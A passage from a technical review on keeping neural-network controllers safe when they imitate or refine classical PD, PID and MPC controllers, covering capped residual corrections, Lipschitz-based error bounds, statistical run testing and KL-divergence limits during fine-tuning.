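In the oscillator experiments, the correction was large enough to span the motor's whole range, and could cancel the PID controller's command entirely. The controller's safety argument does not cover such a policy. The engineer can restore the argument by limiting the size of the correction:

u = k(x) + c·tanh(f(x))

The tanh keeps the added term from exceeding c, so if the controller tolerates errors up to c, the policy is safe whatever the network's weights are. The guarantee holds before, during and after training, even if the reward is badly chosen. A uniform error bound for a clone is much harder to prove. Exploration noise has to go inside the tanh, or the sum of the noise and the added term can exceed c.

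If the pole is released at rest, capping the correction at 1.57 rad/s² keeps it inside 9°. A cap of 1.04 rad/s² does the same for every start in the ellipse. If the motor clips the sum of the PD command and the correction, the guarantee still holds as long as the PD command alone is within the motor's range, because clipping then only makes the correction smaller.

Even a capped correction can improve performance a good deal. If the correction pushes inward at 1.04 rad/s² until the pole reaches 1° and then stops, the pole recovers from rest at 9° in 0.60 seconds instead of 1.35 and stays within 1° afterwards. A cap of 0.5 rad/s² leaves about half the allowance for gusts and sensor errors, and recovery then takes 0.80 seconds. The correction can also make performance worse. At the cap of 1.04 rad/s², a poorly trained network could keep the pole safe but leave it leaning at 6° indefinitely.

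Some methods limit the correction more loosely. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* mentions one that penalises the difference between the final and original actions, and another, Policy Decorator, that sets an upper limit on it. A penalty discourages large corrections but doesn't rule them out in any particular state, so it cannot replace the cap in the safety argument. *Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts* (2026) uses a bounded correction around a frozen policy, which is itself learned.

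A fixed cap is stricter than necessary because it ignores direction. For a pole at rest at 8.9°, an inward correction of any size lowers the Lyapunov function V, and an outward one is harmless up to 1.55 rad/s². Cao and colleagues therefore limit the correction's effect instead of its size, requiring V to fall at every step by at least a set fraction of the decrease that the controller guarantees. The network's structure doesn't enforce this condition, so they test it on a selected set of safety-critical scenarios. The policy could still break it in a state outside that set.

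### Choosing among safe gains

A learning algorithm can also choose the controller's gains and leave the motor commands to the controller. *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory* (2026) takes this approach for robot arms. It builds on a method that learned corrections to the joint torques. On arms with many joints, that method's safety shield was active up to about 70% of the time.

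Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026), in *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes*, go further and let the algorithm choose only from a finite table of gains that they have already shown to stabilise the system. Their example is a simulated quadcopter that flies to a point and hovers. A deep Q-learning program picks a row of the table according to the current state. Every row is supposed to be safe, so the program can explore by picking rows at random. The researchers compared four ways of choosing, with 40 ten-second runs each:

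| Choice of gains | Unsafe runs | Average reward | Average number of switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 0 | −1,873 | 27 |
| Learned policy, 10% random | 0 | −1,914 | 206 |
| Learned policy, 30% random | 0 | −2,143 | 515 |
| Entirely random | 0 | −2,353 | 987 |

Learning improved the reward, but safety did not depend on learning. The largest pitch angle in any run was 0.314 rad with the learned policy and 0.328 rad with random choice. The 40 safe runs are encouraging but limited evidence of safety, since the true failure rate could still be as high as 7% at 95% confidence.

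The proof also has a gap, because it covers only controllers whose gains stay fixed. Tsai and colleagues prove stability for each set of gains with a separate Lyapunov function, but switching between two stable controllers can be unstable. For example, with a velocity gain of 1, an angle gain of either 20 or 40 balances the pole. But if the program uses 40 while the pole moves towards upright and 20 while it moves away, each swing is 19% larger than the last, and a pole released at 3° passes 9° after about five seconds.

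Tsai and colleagues make the program hold each choice for a fixed number of time steps. Holding gains for long enough can prevent this kind of instability, but the random policy still switched 987 times in runs of 1,000 steps, so the rule barely limited its switching.

A single Lyapunov function V for the whole table extends the guarantee to switching between gains. The pole's ellipse V ≤ 0.0272 is invariant under all three gain pairs (20 and 7, 25 and 14.9, 30 and 9), so the pole stays in the ellipse however often and in whatever order a program switches among them.

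Finding a larger set of safe gains is often the hard part. On the linear pole, any angle gain above 10 with a positive velocity gain is stable, but *Stability-Preserving Automatic Tuning of PID Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the stable region of PID gains as usually extremely difficult to obtain. Its method tries gains without knowing whether they are stable and returns to a conservative PID controller when the running cost gets too high. This run-time check reacts only after performance has worsened.

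For some systems, a large family of safe controllers follows directly from theory. In *Structured Neural-PI Control with End-to-End Stability and Output Tracking Guarantees*, Cui, Jiang and colleagues (2023) replace the constant gains of a PI controller with trainable nonlinear functions. Each function must be strictly *monotone*, which for a single variable means that a larger error always produces a larger response. They build the functions to be monotone for any choice of weights, and prove that the controlled system is then stable near its target and settles exactly on it.

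In simulations of traffic and power networks, these controllers cut the control cost of reaching the target by at least 30% compared with the best linear ones. With an ordinary neural network trained on six-second runs, a 20-vehicle convoy appeared stable for about ten seconds before the vehicles' speeds diverged. The proof covers only *passive* systems, which roughly speaking cannot release more energy than they receive. The upright pole is not passive, since it falls with the motor off. The proof also does not account for noise or guarantee that the state stays within a chosen safe region.

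### Handing control over gradually

All of these policies need the controller for as long as the machine runs. Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues (2026), in *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique*, use it only during training. At each step, both the controller and a learning network propose an action. The machine takes the network's action if either of these conditions holds:

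- The estimated future reward of that action exceeds the best estimate so far in the episode by a small margin.
- A random draw succeeds. At step k of the episode, its probability is p·λᵏ.

Otherwise the controller acts. The program raises p and λ between episodes, and when both reach 1 the network makes every decision. In the experiments, both reached 1 after 2.7 million of the 3 million training steps.

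One task was to steer an underwater vehicle to a target at the surface while avoiding a contaminated zone. The starting controller consisted of two PD loops that ignored the zone. In the other task, a wheeled robot had to collect a moving treasure and then reach a goal, starting from a proportional controller that steered straight for the goal. The researchers used two standard learning algorithms, TD3 and SAC, and also trained residual policies for comparison. These are the results after the controller's removal:

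| Policy | Vehicle reached target | Depth into zone | Robot reached goal | Treasure collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller alone | 100% | 0.54 | 100% | 17.3% |
| Gradual transfer, TD3 | 99.2% | 0.010 | 94.1% | 99.8% |
| Gradual transfer, SAC | 99.5% | 0.005 | 85.1% | 99.6% |
| Residual, TD3 | 95.6% | 0.021 | 76.2% | 99.3% |
| Residual, SAC | 99.1% | 0.012 | 66.6% | 98.9% |

The networks learned the parts of the task that the controllers didn't cover, but lost some of the controllers' reliability. The loss was small for the vehicle and much larger for the robot. The residual policies reached the goal less often even though they kept the controller throughout, so adding a learned correction to a controller's output doesn't preserve the controller's behaviour if the correction can override it.

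Bolychev and colleagues offer an explanation for the high success rates during training. While λ is below 1, the network can act only a finite number of times in an endless episode. The estimated reward has an upper limit, so it can reach a new high only a finite number of times. The random draws succeed p/(1 − λ) times on average, which was 160 for the vehicle at the start. After the network's last action, the controller acts alone and reaches the goal as it normally would.

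Reaching a goal eventually is a weaker requirement than staying in a safe region, and the researchers say their method does not guarantee that the policy respects constraints. The random draws succeed most often at the start of an episode. With the vehicle's initial settings, the network would control the first ten steps in more than 10% of episodes. If it pushed an upright pole outward at 5 rad/s² for ten steps, at 50 steps a second, the pole would reach 5.9° and be moving outward at 61°/s. The PD law would bring it back, but only after it had passed 9°. A designer who needs safety during the handover would have to combine this method with a cap or a filter.

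### When a copy is still worth making

Keeping the controller is not always possible or useful. A residual policy runs the controller at every step, which takes almost no computation for a PD law. But Hertneck and colleagues' MPC took 0.71 seconds to choose each action, and a residual policy built on it would be just as slow. When speed is the reason for replacing the controller, the final policy has to work without it. Gradual transfer can also produce such a policy, provided the engineer can run the slow controller during training, for example in a simulator that pauses while the controller computes each action.

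The final policy may also lack the measurements that the controller needs, as in the SAFE-GIL test where the clone had to steer an aircraft from camera images. The engineer could still keep the controller by training a network to estimate the state from each image and passing the estimate to the controller. On the pole, errors of 1° in the angle and 5°/s in the velocity would change the PD law's command by at most 0.96 rad/s², just within the allowance of 1.04. But the estimates would have to be that accurate for every image the camera might produce, so the engineer would still need a uniform error bound on a network, now for its state estimates instead of its actions.

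Sometimes only recordings of the controller's behaviour are available, because the demonstrator was a person or the controller is sealed inside a commercial product. Bolychev and colleagues distinguish between methods that learn from such recordings and methods that can call a controller during training. All the approaches in this section except the exact PID network belong to the second group. If the engineer knows that the recordings came from a PID controller, fitting its three gains is better than fitting a general network, provided the recordings are varied enough to determine the gains.

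Finally, keeping the controller may limit what the policy can do. The limit comes from the cap on the correction or from the table of safe gains, since an uncapped correction can produce any command within the motor's range. The treasure-collecting robot's controller always turns towards the goal, so to hold a course 45° away from it, a correction would have to cancel a steering command of 0.79 rad/s. A cap below that would make such a course impossible. If the best behaviour is far from the controller's, the engineer has to give up the simple guarantee. A clone can be trained further without this limit, but it lacks the guarantee.

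None of these reasons applied to the behaviour policy in Lim and colleagues' CartPole experiment. The PID controller was fast, the simulator supplied the full state, and the program could call the controller at any time. Lim and colleagues could have avoided imitation error by adding noise directly to the controller's output when collecting the data.

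## Can the imitation error be bounded at every state?

Training measures an average imitation error, so an engineer who relies on the controller's margin has to bound the maximum error over the invariant set. An engineer who relies on better demonstrations doesn't need this bound, but knows only how often the clone failed in tests.

### How a small average hides a large error

Suppose a clone matches the pole's PD law exactly, except at angles above 8°, where its command is 2 rad/s² too far outward. The engineer measures its error on recordings of the PD law with Gaussian noise of 2.5 rad/s². The angle then has a standard deviation of 1.7°, so only about 1.5 recorded states in a million lie above 8°. Over a very long recording, the root-mean-square error is about 0.0025 rad/s². The ellipse stays invariant for errors up to 1.04 rad/s², so the clone looks about 400 times more accurate than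 it needs to be. A recording of 100,000 states, which takes about half an hour at 50 states a second, most likely contains no state above 8°, in which case the measured error is zero.

But a pole released at rest at 8.1° passes 9° after a third of a second and ends up leaning at 11.5°.

If a share p of the states has an error of size E and the rest have none, the mean squared error is pE². A small mean squared error limits E only if p has a lower bound well above zero, and training does not ensure that.

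A network can do well on average and still fail at many states. In *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Wang, Margellos and Cannon (2026) trained a network to imitate an MPC for two connected water tanks by minimising the mean squared error over 6,372 states. The network outputs a plan of the next ten pump commands. Its plan met all the MPC's constraints at only 38.56% of those states. Adding an optimisation step that repairs faulty plans raised the share to 99.92%. A faulty plan does not always lead to an accident, because the controller replans at every step.

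### Testing whole runs

An engineer can run the clone many times in a simulator and count the failures. If the true failure rate were 1% or more, the chance of seeing no failure in N independent runs would be at most 0.99ᴺ, which falls below 1% at N = 459. So 459 runs without a failure support a failure rate below 1% with 99% confidence. The number of runs needed doesn't depend on how many state variables the machine has. It does grow as the target rate shrinks, and showing a rate below one in a million with the same confidence takes about 4.6 million runs without a failure.

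Karg, Alamo and Lucia (2019), in *Probabilistic performance validation of deep learning-based robust NMPC controllers*, extend the calculation to tests that allow some failures and compare several clones. To show a failure rate of at most ε with confidence 1 − δ, for M clones that each may fail up to r − 1 times, it is enough to have

N ≥ (1/ε) · [ r − 1 + ln(M/δ) + √(2(r − 1)·ln(M/δ)) ]

For one clone and no failures, this gives 461, slightly more than the exact 459. Testing ten clones on the same runs raises it to 691, and allowing one clone five failures raises it to 1,640.

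The correction for M matters because engineers usually retrain a clone that fails its test. Suppose ten clones each have a true failure rate of 1%. Each has a 1% chance of completing 459 runs without a failure, so the chance that at least one of them passes is nearly 10%. Hertneck and colleagues add runs when a test is inconclusive and retrain the network if the maximum number of runs is not enough, so their procedure needs a similar correction whenever it takes more than one attempt. However, their test was more cautious than necessary in using Hoeffding's inequality, which is loose when failures are rare. With the binomial distribution, the same results would support a failure rate below 0.2% instead of the 1% they set out to show.

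Karg and colleagues applied their test to a simulated kite that tows a boat. The kite has three state variables, and the clone imitates a robust MPC. They use the test to choose among clones of several versions of this MPC that keep different distances from the limits. Every test run has its own starting state, wind, sensor noise and initial error in the estimated state. The test therefore covers the state estimator as well as the clone, whereas a bound on the imitation error would cover only the clone.

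The result holds only for the conditions of the test. Suppose the engineer tests the flawed clone by releasing the pole at rest from random angles within 5° of upright. The clone matches the PD law there, so the pole never gets near 8° and every run is safe, however many the engineer makes. The engineer correctly concludes that fewer than 1% of such runs fail, but if a user later starts the pole at 8.1°, every run fails. Drawing starting angles from the whole range up to 9° would have exposed the flaw, with about 25 failures in 459 runs.

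If conditions change after the test but no scenario becomes more than K times as likely as it was in the test, the failure rate is at most K times the upper bound that the test established. No such K exists for scenarios that the test never included, such as new starting states, stronger wind, longer runs, or faults that the simulator does not model.

Testing random states gives weaker evidence than testing whole runs. Wang, Margellos and Cannon divide the tanks' starting states into small regions and bound how much more the network's repaired plan costs than the MPC's best plan. If the extra cost is small enough at every state, the water levels stay in an invariant set and settle near their targets. They estimate the cost of the network's plan in each region from 165 random states, which gives 99% confidence that the bound holds for at least 95% of the region. They note that this does not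 by itself prove stability, because the bound may fail at some states. Feedback can carry a machine into the remaining 5% and keep it there, as the flawed clone does with the pole above 8°.

### Limiting how sharply the commands change

Checking the imitation error exactly at a few states can bound it at all the states between them if neither controller's command can change much over a short distance. The *Lipschitz constant* of a function is the largest ratio of a change in its output to the corresponding change in its input. For a function of one variable, it is the steepest slope.

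Let L_C be the Lipschitz constant of the reference controller and L_N that of the clone. Let ε_D be the clone's largest error at any training state, and suppose that every state in the set lies within a distance d of some training state. Then the imitation error at every state is at most

ε_D + (L_C + L_N)·d

Between any state and its nearest training state, the controller's command changes by at most L_C·d and the clone's by at most L_N·d. The two commands differ by at most ε_D at the training state, so they differ by at most ε_D + (L_C + L_N)·d at the original state.

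This settles the matter for the pole. The PD law's Lipschitz constant is √(20² + 7²), or 21.2. Suppose the engineer keeps the clone's constant below 25 and finds a largest error of 0.1 rad/s² on a grid with 1° and 1°/s spacing. No state is farther than 0.71° (0.0123 in radians) from a grid point, so the error is at most

0.1 + 46.2 × 0.0123 = 0.67 rad/s²

The PD law's ellipse is provably invariant for errors up to 0.83 rad/s². About 950 evaluations of the formula, plus a few for points just outside the edge, therefore prove that the clone keeps the pole within 9°. The remaining margin of 0.16 rad/s² covers the effect of holding each command between updates at 500 updates a second, but not at 50. The flawed clone cannot pass this check because its command jumps at 8° and so has no finite Lipschitz constant. A steeper clone needs a finer grid. With a Lipschitz constant of 100, the spacing must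 shrink to about half a degree, which raises the number of points to about 4,000.

Alsmeier, Theiner and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks*, prove this bound for clones of an MPC. They trained two small networks on 350 grid points to imitate an MPC that swings up a simulated 1 kg pendulum. The first network minimised only the mean squared error. For the second, they also penalised large weights and any difference between the network's slope and the MPC's slope at each point. These penalties cut the largest error at a grid point from 3.23 to 1.82 N·m and the network's Lipschitz constant from 384 to 208.

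Neither network is close to a useful guarantee. If the 350 points form a square grid, some states are about 0.19 from the nearest point, and the bound for the better network is at least 1.82 + 208 × 0.19, or about 41 N·m. Gravity exerts a torque of at most 9.8 N·m on this pendulum. Reducing the bound to 3 N·m would take about 390,000 points, even if the MPC's Lipschitz constant were zero.

Both networks got the pendulum upright, but they broke a constraint 47% and 40% of the time along the way. The better network's command never differed from the MPC's by more than 0.65 N·m during its run. The bound was therefore very loose along this path, but even the actual error was too large for an MPC designed without any margin for it.

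A grid with 100 points per axis has 10⁴ points for a machine with two state variables, 10⁸ for one with four, and 10²⁴ for one with twelve, such as the helicopter. Hertneck and colleagues' MPC took 0.71 seconds per action, so labelling 10⁸ points with it would take one computer more than two years. A PD formula is much faster to evaluate, but even at a billion evaluations a second, 10²⁴ points would take about 30 million years.

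### The October 2026 procedure

In October 2026, Alsmeier and colleagues turned the bound into a complete design procedure, which they used for the vertical drone and the four-concentration reactor described earlier. It works as follows:

1. Choose the error ε that the MPC must tolerate and a smaller error ε_D that the network should reach on its training data. Design the MPC to tolerate ε.
2. Set a limit L_N on the network's Lipschitz constant and estimate the MPC's constant L_C.
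3. Compute the distance d = (ε − ε_D)/(L_C + L_N).
4. Estimate the MPC's invariant set, cover it with points so that no state is farther than d from one of them, and compute the MPC's action at every point.
5. Train the network on these actions. Multiplying the largest gains of its layers gives an upper limit on its Lipschitz constant. Whenever a training step pushes this product above L_N, scale all the weights down until it fits.
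6. Accept the network if its largest training error is at most ε_D. Otherwise retrain it or change the design.

The reactor, with four state variables, is their largest example. The MPC tolerates errors of 0.05, the target for the training error was 0.01, and the two Lipschitz constants were 3.15 and 3.5. This gives a distance of 0.0060, and covering the invariant set took 6,417,883 points. The trained network has three hidden layers of 32 neurons, and its largest training error was 0.0014. The network takes 0.59 ms per action on average. The MPC takes 20.73 ms, so computing its actions for the training set takes about 37 hours on one processor thread.

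The drone needed 1,231,052 points although it has only two state variables. Its controller reacts more sharply than the reactor's, with a Lipschitz constant of about 20. Its altitude range is also about 2,700 times the permitted distance, while the range of each concentration in the reactor is only 67 times that distance. A controller that reacts less sharply, on a small set, can therefore make up for two extra dimensions but is unlikely to make up for ten.

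The "certified" guarantee in the paper's title depends on two numerical estimates. The researchers estimated the MPC's Lipschitz constant as the largest slope measured at 10,000 states, so the controller may be steeper between them. They added no explicit margin for this, but the network was more accurate than it had to be, so the bound would still hold if the true constant were as high as 4.6, 45% above the estimate. The second estimate, the invariant set, also comes from a grid of test points.

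The bound also requires the nearest training state to lie in the same smooth piece of the MPC's law as the state in question, because the law can have kinks or jumps where a constraint becomes active. Alsmeier and colleagues acknowledge that dense coverage alone does not ensure this. A PD law always meets this condition because it is smooth everywhere, and its Lipschitz constant follows from the gains.

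### Computing the worst case exactly

For some networks, a computer can find the largest imitation error without a grid. In a *ReLU* network, each hidden neuron outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning it divides the state space into many regions with flat sides and computes a linear function plus a constant in each one. An MPC with a linear model, linear constraints and a quadratic cost is also piecewise linear. The difference between the two is therefore piecewise linear too, so its largest value is at a corner of some region.

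There are too many corners to list, since 70 neurons have more than 10²¹ combinations of on and off. *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* (Fabiani and Goulart, 2021) writes the search as a *mixed-integer linear program*, a linear optimisation problem in which some variables must be 0 or 1. These variables record which neurons are on and which constraints of the MPC are active. The solver rules out whole groups of combinations at once. It returns the largest error and the state where it occurs, and the engineer can add this state to the training data. DAgger, by contrast, finds states with large errors only if the clone reaches them.

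They tested the method on chains of two to four masses joined by springs and dampers, with four to eight state variables and up to three inputs. The networks had 41 to 73 neurons. Finding the largest error took between 13 seconds and 35 minutes on a laptop, and adding inputs lengthened the search much more than adding state variables. The largest errors ranged from 0.002 to 0.283 for commands between −1 and 1.

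In all six cases the error was below the limit that guarantees the system converges to the neighbourhood of the target and its states stay within their constraints. To guarantee convergence to the target itself, the Lipschitz constant of the error near the target must also be below a limit, and four of the six networks met this condition. These limits were large, from 0.47 to 1.78. Fabiani and Goulart accepted a very slow guaranteed rate of convergence to get a larger tolerance, and they estimated some of the quantities behind the limits numerically. Chains of springs and dampers also come to rest without any control, so an unstable machine such as the pole would probably tolerate less error.

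A PD law is a single linear piece, so only the neurons need 0-or-1 variables. A ReLU clone of the pole's controller, with two hidden layers of 30 neurons, would be within the range of sizes Fabiani and Goulart tested. An engineer who wants this check has to choose ReLU before training, because a tanh network has no linear pieces.

### Certifying the clone without its teacher

A clone can differ a good deal from its teacher and still be safe. Consider this one-neuron clone of the pole's PD law, which never commands more than 5 rad/s²:

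u = −5·tanh((20θ + 7θ')/5)

Where the PD law commands 4.8 rad/s², its largest command in the ellipse, this clone gives only 3.7. The error of 1.07 rad/s² exceeds the 1.04 that the ellipse can tolerate, so the margin argument fails. But tanh(z) always lies between 0.77z and z over the range that matters here. The clone's command is therefore the PD command multiplied by some factor s between 0.77 and 1, and the Lyapunov function V changes at the rate

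V' = −(2s − 1)θ² + 3.84(1 − s)θθ' − (1.1s − 0.1)θ'²

This is negative away from upright for every s from 0.72 to 1, so V falls throughout the ellipse and the clone keeps the pole within 9°. The clone's error is large, but it only weakens the command. A bound on the size of the error must also allow for errors in the worst direction.

Yin and colleagues apply this reasoning to whole networks. They compute the range of inputs that each neuron can receive while the state is within its limits. Over that range, the neuron's activation function lies between two straight lines, as tanh does above. They then look for a matrix P such that xᵀPx decreases on the linear model for every set of activation functions between those lines, including the network's own. For fixed weights, this is a convex problem that standard solvers handle reliably.

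They build the conditions into imitation training by minimising

η₁ · (imitation loss) − η₂ · log(size of the ellipse)

subject to those conditions. The weights and the ellipse depend on each other, so the program alternates between them. It adjusts the weights by gradient descent, then solves a convex problem for the ellipse, then raises the penalty on any remaining mismatch between the two.

The ratio of η₂ to η₁ controls the trade-off between accuracy and stability. On a model of a small aircraft, raising η₂ from 5 to 20 gave a larger certified ellipse and a clone that matched its teacher less closely. On a model of a car's steering, raising η₂ from 100 to 500 increased the measure of the ellipse's size from 543 to 663 and moved the car's path further from the teacher's. Closer imitation is therefore not always safer. Both aircraft clones had a larger certified ellipse than the one computed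 for their teacher, a standard linear controller.

The guarantees apply to linear models, and Yin and colleagues leave out uncertainty about the model. This is a serious gap in their pendulum example, where the permitted angles reach 2.5 radians, or 143°. At that angle, the gravitational torque in the linear model is four times the true value. Training also stopped with a small mismatch between the weights and the certified solution, so an engineer should solve the convex problem again with the final weights. Doubling the number of neurons can multiply the solver's computation by about 64, which limits the size of the network. Their networks had 20 to 32 neurons.

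*Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications (extended version)* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to uncertain models. It represents the unknown part of the machine by an *integral quadratic constraint*, an inequality that limits how strongly that part can respond to its inputs. The ellipse is then valid for every machine whose unknown part satisfies the inequality.

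They also let the network update its command at irregular times to save communication. In one version, a monitor sends the network a new state only when the state has moved far enough from the last one sent. In the other, the program calculates in advance when the next update is due. The stability conditions account for the error from holding an old command. Their example is again an inverted pendulum, so it does not show whether the method can handle larger machines.

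### Which machines each route suits

| Route | What it covers | Largest example | Model required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing runs | A stated share of runs under the test's conditions | 3 states, but the number of runs is the same for any machine | Any simulator |
| Lipschitz constants and dense data | Every state, if the constants are right | 4 states, 6.4 million points | Smooth, may be nonlinear |
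| Exact worst case | Every state | 8 states, up to 73 neurons | Linear, with a ReLU network |
| Lyapunov conditions in training | Every start in an ellipse, without a bound on the imitation error | 4 states, up to 32 neurons | Linear |

A bound at every state is realistic for a machine with two to four state variables and a good model, and for one with up to about eight if the model is linear and the network is small. For a twelve-variable nonlinear machine with a single large network, or a clone that steers from camera images, only the first route has been practical. Margin in the controller then supports a claim about most runs rather than all of them.

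These limits are less severe for PD and PID controllers. A drone or helicopter with twelve state variables often has several separate control loops, and a PD loop uses only an error and its rate of change. If the engineer clones each loop with a separate network that takes only those two inputs, each network's imitation error depends only on them. Six such loops need six grids of 10⁴ points instead of one grid of 10²⁴. The engineer still has to find an invariant set for the whole machine and work out how much imitation error that set tolerates, which is likely to be the harder task with twelve state variables.

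## Does safety survive when the cloned policy is improved for reward?

A bound on the imitation error covers the cloned policy, but not the versions that reinforcement learning produces when it changes the network's weights to earn more reward. An engineer could certify each new version, but training may produce thousands of them, and each may control the machine before the next replaces it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that once a pretrained policy starts to collect new data for fine-tuning, it has to meet the same safety requirements as any other controller in operation.

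Many methods therefore keep the new policy close to the behaviour policy, in the hope that the new policy will inherit its safety. They usually measure closeness with the KL divergence.

### How much safety closeness preserves

Let π_b be the behaviour policy and π the new one, and suppose that the KL divergence of π from π_b is at most κ in every state. The probability of a run of T steps is the probability of its starting state multiplied, for each step, by the policy's probability of the action and the machine's probability of the next state. If we divide the probability of a run under π by its probability under π_b, the starting-state and machine probabilities cancel, leaving a product of T ratios of action probabilities. The logarithm of this product is a sum of T terms, each of which averages at most κ over runs under π, so the KL divergence of the new distribution of runs from the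 old one is at most Tκ.

*Pinsker's inequality* states that the total variation distance between two distributions is at most the square root of half their KL divergence. "The run contains an unsafe step" is one event, so

P(unsafe run under π) ≤ P(unsafe run under π_b) + √(Tκ/2)

For T = 500, κ = 0.0001 allows a rise of 16 percentage points. Limiting the rise to 1 point requires κ ≤ 0.0000004.

With κ this small, the policy can hardly change as it learns. If both policies add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the KL divergence is the squared difference between their average commands, divided by 2σ². On the pole, with σ = 2.5 rad/s², the stricter limit lets the average command change by only 0.0022 rad/s². The PD law's ellipse allows errors more than 400 times as large because it takes into account that the PD law corrects deviations. The KL argument uses no information about the machine,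 so any change in behaviour counts as a possible accident.

The engineer can get a better bound by first measuring how safe the behaviour policy is. If it is unsafe in a fraction p of runs and the new policy in a larger fraction q, then

q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ Tκ

With p = 0.1% and κ = 0.0001, q is at most 2.3%, instead of the 16% that Pinsker's inequality allows. Keeping the rise to at most 1 percentage point now requires only κ ≤ 0.000033. If p is exactly zero, q must also be zero for any finite κ, but a policy with Gaussian noise is rarely perfectly safe to begin with.

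*SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) limits the ratio of probabilities instead. If the new policy never makes any action more than α times as likely as the base policy does, no run of T steps becomes more than αᵀ times as likely. The chance of an unsafe run is therefore at most ε·αᵀ, where ε is an upper bound on that chance under the base policy. To enforce the limit, the program replaces the new policy's distribution at every step with the nearest one that satisfies it. For Gaussian policies, the replacement must have less noise than the base policy, because with equal noise even a small shift of the mean makes some extreme actions more than α times as likely.

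This bound keeps small risks small over short runs, but it grows exponentially with the length of the run. For the bound to at most double the risk over 500 steps, α must be no more than 1.0014. On the pole with σ = 2.5 rad/s², the average command could then change by at most 0.0035 rad/s².

Cloete and colleagues kept runs short in their test, in which a simulated robot had 21 steps to reach a goal without entering a hazard. About 10,000 runs of the base policy gave ε = 0.9%. They then trained the policy for speed under the limit:

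- With α = 1.12, successful runs became 2% shorter and the bound on violations rose to 10%.
- By α = 1.25 the bound had reached 100%, so it no longer guaranteed anything.
- With α = 100, runs were 14% shorter, yet 1,000 test runs still supported a violation rate below about 2.5%, as they had at α = 1.12.

The trained policy was much safer than guaranteed. Training under the limit also mattered, because at α = 100 a policy trained without regard to the hazard and limited only afterwards drove, on average, through the hazard.

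### Why a penalty is not a limit

Safe-Support Q-Learning penalizes KL divergence with weight λ but sets no maximum. In the earlier example, the behaviour policy goes left 90% of the time and the Q-values are 10 for left and 12 for right. With λ = 1, the learned policy's divergence in this state is 0.41, about eight times the total that κ = 0.0001 allows for a 500-step run. To get the divergence below 0.0000004, λ would have to be about 670, and the learned policy would then go right 10.03% of the time, compared with the behaviour policy's 10%.

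The size of the change also depends on Q, which may be wrong. If the network overestimates an action's value by 5 and λ is 1, the odds of that action rise by a factor of about 148, so the penalty is weakest where the error in Q is largest.

Ju and colleagues adjust the weight on imitation automatically during training, raising it when the racing policy's average imitation reward falls below a set level and lowering it when the reward is above that level. Compared with training without an imitation reward, this cut the best lap time from 67.2 to 66.2 seconds and the average distance from the reference line from 0.77 to 0.29 m. The weight rises only after the policy has drifted enough to bring its average imitation reward below the set level, and the method did not prevent the early spins and departures from the track.

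Other methods remove the penalty when online training begins. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) uses a penalty to keep the policy close to its data during offline training, then drops it online because it may hinder adaptation. After that, nothing in the training objective keeps the policy near the behaviour it started from.

### Staying close to an unsafe clone

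A policy with zero divergence from the clone still repeats the clone's mistakes. The clone that matches the PD law up to 8° but pushes too far outward beyond that angle will let the pole pass 9°, and so will any policy with zero divergence from it.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that a policy close to the clone in KL divergence can be far from the controller, even if the clone is close to the controller. Suppose that in some state the PID controller always pushes left, while the clone pushes right 1% of the time. The controller's divergence from the clone is only 0.01, so the clone looks accurate. A new policy that behaves exactly like the clone has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the controller, because the controller never pushes right.

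Learning can also make the mistake more likely. A method that limits the *average* divergence to 0.0001 per step allows a total of 0.05 over 500 steps. If a run visits the state once and all of that divergence occurs there, the policy can push right 5.5% of the time instead of 1%.

Cohen and colleagues argue that this is a general weakness of imitation in unfamiliar states. An imitator that has never seen the demonstrator in such a state cannot rule out many actions, so it gives some probability to actions the demonstrator would never take. A learner rewarded for those actions can then choose them while diverging little from the imitator. For an idealised Bayesian imitator, they prove that the safe limit on divergence grows extremely slowly as demonstrations accumulate. They tested the idea on a language model, not a physical controller. As a remedy, they propose an imitator that asks for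 help when uncertain, much as PI-SRL hands unfamiliar states to its teacher.

With a hand-designed controller, a simpler remedy is to measure the divergence from the controller itself. If both policies use the same Gaussian noise, the program can compute this divergence in any state from the controller's formula, so the clone's mistakes don't affect it.

### Smoothing gives excluded actions a chance

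To keep the KL divergence finite, Lim and colleagues smooth the behaviour policy in their target, replacing π_b with

(1 − η)·π_b(a|s) + η/|A|

where |A| is the number of actions and η is the probability of choosing at random. Data collection still uses the original π_b.

If the smoothed policy ran the machine with η = 0.01, the probability of at least one random choice over 500 steps would be 99.3%. This figure does not apply directly to the final policy, whose formula multiplies the smoothed probabilities by exp(Q/λ).

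The learned policy's probability of taking an action that π_b excludes depends on a Q-value for which the program has no data. If π_b never goes right in some state, smoothing with η = 0.01 gives going right a probability of 0.5%. If its Q-value is 2 higher than the other action's and λ = 1, the learned policy goes right 3.6% of the time. On FrozenLake the untrained values stayed at zero, which helps the method because the only reward there is positive. In a task where every reward is a penalty, such as one for energy use, an untrained zero would be the highest value in the table.

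One random push won't necessarily cause an accident. At 50 updates a second, a push of 5 rad/s² changes the pole's speed by 5.7°/s, which the PD law easily corrects when the pole is near upright. But the policy is no longer limited to actions already known to be safe. If the set of actions is finite, the engineer can restore that limit by putting the original π_b back into the formula before deployment, which sets the probability of every excluded action back to zero.

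### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

Some methods keep the new policy closer to the baseline policy where there is less data. *Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping* (SPIBB) starts from a fixed dataset that the baseline collected and counts how often each action occurs in each state. If an action occurs fewer than N_min times in a state, the new policy must give it the same probability there as the baseline does. For the remaining state-action pairs, SPIBB chooses the probabilities that earn the most reward in a model estimated from the data. A softer version lets the new policy depart from the baseline everywhere, but by less where the estimates are more uncertain.

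The guarantee has the form

P(return of new policy ≥ return of baseline − ζ) ≥ 1 − δ

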